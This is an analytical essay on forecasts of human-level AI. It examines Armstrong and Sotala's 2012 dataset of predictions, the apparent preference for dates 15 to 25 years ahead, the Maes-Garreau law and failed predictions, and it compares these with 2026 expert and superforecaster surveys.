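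Some of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. For example, AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. Benjamin Todd is a panel member and had publicly argued that AGI might come by 2030, but he includes his own forecasts and finds that several of them also underestimated progress.

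Expert forecasts of more distant events can be very wrong. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054. By November 2026, AI had solved or helped to solve two of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, with computer-checked proofs. The median forecast was about 28 years too late, whereas the failed predictions in the 2012 database had expected human-level AI too early.

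People who are good at answering short-range questions may not be better at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. The next group of tournament questions, which will be scored in 2030, includes whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

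## Whether predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead

Armstrong and Sotala also looked for patterns in the predicted dates. If people always expect AI in twenty years, or always just before their own deaths, their dates are better evidence about them than about AI. Armstrong and Sotala tested both ideas, then compared the whole collection with the predictions that had already failed.

### The cluster

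Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. The abstract gives the range as 15 to 25 years, which would also include predictions of exactly 15 years.

In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong set out to check the stereotype that any new technology is 20 to 30 years away, and found that 15 to 25 years fitted the data better. Among predictions of up to 75 years, 40% were in that range. Longer predictions gradually became rarer, apart from a small rise at 50 years and twelve predictions beyond 75. Any set of forecasts has some ten-year stretch that is fuller than the others, so a range picked after seeing the graph will look more special than it is. The midpoint rule, which turns "within forty years" into twenty, may also have added predictions to the 15 to 25 year range.

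The suggested motive for predicting AI in about twenty years is that the date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove the predictor wrong during their career. A researcher of 30, unlike one of 50, will still be working when that date arrives, so if people were choosing dates to outlast their careers, younger predictors should have given longer times to AI. AI Impacts found almost no relation between age and time to AI, with a correlation of −0.017. People of any age may still say "twenty years" out of habit, but there is no sign in the data that they chose dates based on when they would retire.

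Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster "weak evidence" that experts prefer to predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead, but in their conclusion they omit "weak" and write that experts were "systematically preferring" this range. The weaker wording is better, because the cluster was less dense in the recount Armstrong made when he and Sotala accepted the correction about experts. In the recount, 36% of all predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, the same share that had previously fallen in the narrower range of 15 to 25 years. Armstrong still saw a clear tendency to choose the wider range in every group except people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

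AI Impacts accepts that there is weak evidence of a tendency to predict AI in about 20 years, but sees little evidence that a bias causes it. A person who gives the same answer decade after decade may be reasoning well. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it has not arrived after 20 years is 0.966^20, or about 50%, so their median forecast is 20 years. If ten years pass without AI and they learn nothing else, their median forecast is still 20 years. The assumption that they learn nothing else is a problem, however, because a lot happened in computing between 1960 and 2012.

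### A fixed distance or a fixed date

The cluster could also have come from people converging on a calendar date. Someone who said "2030" in 2010 might have thought AI was always twenty years off, or might have had a reason to expect it around 2030. We can't tell which from one prediction, but the two explanations imply different predictions in later years. If people always expect AI in twenty years, they will say 2040 in 2020 and 2050 in 2030, whereas if they have a particular date in mind, they will keep saying 2030 as it gets closer.

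A reader of Armstrong's first post added diagonal lines to its scatter plot to mark calendar years. The reader thought he saw several groups: an early one expecting AI by about 2000, a large one that mostly favoured the 2020s and 2030s, a smaller one between 2080 and 2110, and four people who said 2200. Another reader warned that groups found this way in so little data were unlikely to show up again in new data.

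A reader of Armstrong and Sotala's published paper similarly suggested that predictions might cluster at twenty-odd years ahead only because so many people had taken up the subject recently. It seemed to him that experts since the 1970s had been settling on a date of up to about 2050. Armstrong answered that he had seen no sign of a consensus. The only test the reader could think of was to wait and see whether experts still said 2040 in the 2020s and 2030s.

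The edited data slightly favour the explanation that predictions stay a fixed distance ahead over the explanation that they converge on one date. The median year in which AI becomes more likely than not is 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for later ones. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it gives until AI is 0.13, and it should be negative if predictions converge on one date. But with about 60 predictions, a correlation of 0.13 is about one standard error from zero. Most of the predictions also come from the last decade or two of the collection, which is too short a period to separate the two explanations well.

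### The Maes-Garreau law

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, formulated the Maes-Garreau law in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau, who had influenced him. Applied to AI, the law is based on the idea that people hope the technology will save them from dying, which Armstrong and Sotala call a "Rapture of the Nerds".

Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. For the 55 predictions where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, they compared the predicted date with the expected year of death. Only 12 (22%) had the two dates within five years of each other, in either direction. Armstrong's earlier post had used 37 predictions and found 6 (16%). He thought one could perhaps argue that people of about fifty tended to predict AI just within their lifetimes, but the effect was very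 weak.

Neither percentage means much unless we know what to expect if the law were false. If the gaps between predicted date and death were spread evenly over the sixty years that Armstrong and Sotala plotted, from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 9 of the 55 would fall within five years of zero. The actual count of 12 is slightly higher, but not enough to suggest a law. It also includes people who expected to die up to five years before AI arrived, and that prediction could hardly have comforted them.

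The correlation with age is a better test, because it uses every predictor whose age is known and doesn't depend on where the window is drawn. Under the law, a 30-year-old should predict AI in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about fifteen, so the correlation should be strongly negative, but it is −0.017. A few predictions of AI centuries from now could partly hide a real relationship, but the plot of expected deaths showed no strong one either. AI Impacts concludes that the law probably has no substantial effect on AI predictions, and here it agrees with Armstrong and Sotala.

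### The failed predictions

By 2012, 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed without human-level AI. Most of these failed predictions were made before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when interest in the field slumped. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how many years ahead the failed predictions had placed AI and found an "uncanny similarity" to the graphs for experts and non-experts. They inferred that recent predictors might well be making the same mistakes as earlier ones. Armstrong had made the point more strongly in his post, saying it was extraordinarily unlikely that well-informed, unbiased experts would produce the same distribution as their mistaken predecessors.

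AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this inference is wrong, because short predictions fail sooner than long ones. In its made-up example, people's forecasting habits never change. In each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By 2010, all three predictions from 1980 have come due, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000.

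| Time to AI | All predictions | Due by 2010 | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 years | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 years | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The failed predictions average about 17 years and the whole set averages 20, so if people's prediction habits stay the same, the failed predictions should look shorter than the rest. The two groups would look alike in this example only if people in 2010 predicted very differently from everyone before them, for instance by making six predictions of 10 years, three of 20 and none of 30.

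The similarity that Armstrong and Sotala found therefore suggests, if anything, that recent predictors were doing something different from earlier ones. AI Impacts points out that this would count in favor of the recent predictions if the old ones were bad. The problem would be small if the predictions were much shorter than the time between the early and late groups, but in this collection the predictions and the gap are both about twenty years long.

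Armstrong had noticed part of the problem. He pointed out that the failed predictions included none of more than fifty years because nobody in the collection had made such long predictions before the 1990s. But this does not account for predictions of moderate length. For example, a 1975 prediction of AI in forty years would not have counted as failed in 2012, because its date would have been 2015.

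Fifteen predictions are also too few to compare the distributions closely. If 36% of predictions fall 16 to 25 years ahead, a random sample of 15 would contain five or six of them on average, but could easily contain as few as two or as many as nine.

### Before and after 2000

A simpler way to test whether predictors have changed is to compare all early predictions with all late ones, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts did this with the edited data, splitting it at 2000. The two groups look similar. At any given distance into the future, the share of people who expected AI by then differs by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

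This supports Armstrong and Sotala's suspicion only weakly, but better than their own comparison does. There are about 18 predictors from before 2000 and 41 from after. With groups this small, the largest gap between the two distributions would have to be nearly 40 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare distributions. The test could therefore have missed a fairly large change in people's habits.

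The six predictions from before 1980 do look different, since all were for less than 30 years, the median for the whole set. The probability of that happening by chance is 0.5^6, or 1.6%. But when the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 computer scientists in the early 1970s, their median answer was fifty years, later than in most of the ten surveys since 2005 that AI Impacts compared it with. The questionnaire apparently had no options between twenty and fifty years, so the true median could have been lower. Still, the survey had ten times as many people as the collection has from that period, and they were not especially optimistic. The failed predictions of the 1960s may show that the people who made them were too hopeful, without showing that their colleagues were.

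### What has happened to the dates since 2012

The test that the reader proposed in 2012 is now partly possible. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in June. The table compares them with two earlier surveys, one by the Future of Humanity Institute, listed by AI Impacts, and one of published AI researchers, reported in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

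| Year asked | Who answered | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Future of Humanity Institute survey | 2050 | 39 |
| 2023 | Published AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Panel's experts | 2050 | 24 |
| 2026 | Panel's superforecasters | 2047 | 21 |

The median date was 2050 in 2011 and is still 2050 in 2026, so the time to AI has fallen by fifteen years. If people always kept AI the same distance away, the median would have moved to 2065. In 2016 Open Philanthropy noted a similar cluster, around 2040 to 2050, in a chart by Grace that combined the known surveys with the individual predictions. On these figures, the reader who suspected a fixed date was closer to the truth than the stereotype was. Taken alone, though, the 2026 answers still put AI about twenty years away, as in 2012.

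The surveys are only loosely comparable because they asked different people different questions. The older surveys that AI Impacts lists had medians anywhere from 2031 to 2085. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. A stricter definition should produce later dates, so the experts' expected wait for AI may have shortened more than the table suggests.

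On the other hand, the panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' medians were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that point around 2057, about 31 years away rather than 24. This figure is rough because there may be no single expert who held all these views.

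Superforecasters have clearly moved toward earlier dates. In the 2022 tournament they gave about a 20% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Their 2026 answers to a different but comparable question imply about a 40% chance by 2047 (half of 80%). Experts show no sign of having moved in those four years. The few who answered in 2022 gave about 45% by 2050, and the 2026 panel's experts gave an implied 40%. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys have shifted consistently toward earlier dates over a longer period. They also warn that anchoring affects such surveys, and it may partly explain why mid-century has stayed so popular.

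The panel's estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose, which also counts against the idea that predictions stay a fixed distance ahead. On a ten-level scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Someone who kept pushing AI further away should have expected a slightly smaller effect by 2040. However, most people barely changed their answers, and while 15% raised theirs by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by that much.

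The 2012 test could identify only predictions that were too early, because nobody can show that a date is too late until AI arrives. Forecasts of smaller steps can be wrong in either direction, and recent ones have mostly underestimated progress. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. This was well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

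The median of the original 95 dates is 2030, so fewer than half can have passed by now. A prediction made in 2010 for 16 to 25 years ahead gives a date between 2026 and 2035, so the dates in the cluster are only starting to arrive. Some forecasters now expect an important step near the early end of that range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI would probably be able to replace all of a leading company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The most bullish of them had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. If they are wrong, this will be clear in about a year, so the motive that Armstrong and Sotala described can't explain their choice of date.
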